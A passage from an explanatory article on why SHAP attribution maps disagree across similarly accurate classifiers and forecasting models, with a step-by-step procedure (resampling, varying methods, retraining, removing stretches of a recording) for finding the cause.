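If training produces the last two models equally often, their average map is 0.5 and 0.5, which describes neither of them. The first model, in which either pattern is a sufficient reason for the prediction, has the same map. A reader therefore cannot tell from the average whether one model has redundant evidence or different models disagree. If the hospital's classifier is the second model, corrupting the early window will change the diagnosis, which a reader could not predict from the tied scores.

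Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH does not alter the deployed model. For debugging, they recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. This is good advice for individual diagnoses too. The average is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which parts of a heartbeat are informative about a disease, since that question isn't about any particular network.

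### Models that also disagree in their outputs

Similarly accurate models can give different outputs as well as different explanations. For *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 kinds of forecasting network on 11 datasets and kept the models within 5% of the lowest validation error. For one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of these models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. At least one model predicted an increase and another a decrease at 80% of forecast steps, averaged over the datasets, although typically only about 20% of the models were in the minority.

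These results concern forecasts, and Albini and colleagues leave attributions to future work. But the results suggest a precaution for classifiers, which is to check that two models give a recording the same label before comparing their maps. If the labels differ, the maps explain different outputs, so a difference between the maps does not indicate a fault.

### Separating the causes

Someone with conflicting maps of one recording can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

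1. Keep the model, the method and all settings fixed, and repeat the calculation with new random samples. If the maps differ, increase the number of samples until they agree. Repeat this check for every new model.
2. Keep the model fixed and vary the method, using the same class score, baseline and segments throughout. Where the maps disagree, remove the disputed stretches from the recording, first one at a time and then together. If the label survives each removal but not the joint one, the stretches are redundant evidence. If a map marks a stretch whose removal never changes the score, alone or with the others, that map is probably wrong.
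3. Keep the method and settings fixed and vary the model. Retrain with several seeds, and keep the models that are about as accurate and give the recording the same label. Then repeat the removals on each model. If the models respond differently, they rely on different evidence. If they respond alike and only the maps differ, the method is the more likely cause.

Caraker and colleagues ran a version of the first and third steps on a table of tumour measurements. With one small neural network, repeated runs of KernelSHAP ranked 11% of feature pairs in an unstable order, which fell to 4% with more background samples. Across 20 retrained networks, the figure was 87%, so sampling noise was the smaller source of instability. But in most of their experiments, each new seed also changed the split between training and test data. When they held the split fixed for boosted trees, the number of unstable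 pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435, so part of the 87% may come from the data split.

They also compared SHAP and permutation importance across retrained trees. Of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 97% were also unstable under permutation importance. They take this as a sign that correlated features, rather than the method, cause the instability. However, permutation importance was unstable for 91% of all pairs, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 91%. Neither comparison included removals, which would have shown whether the models responded differently.

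Testing two disputed stretches by removal takes only four runs of the classifier for each replacement value, including the run on the intact recording. Retraining takes much more computation, and a hospital that buys a finished classifier usually cannot do it. The hospital can still carry out the first two steps, which need only the network that made the diagnosis.
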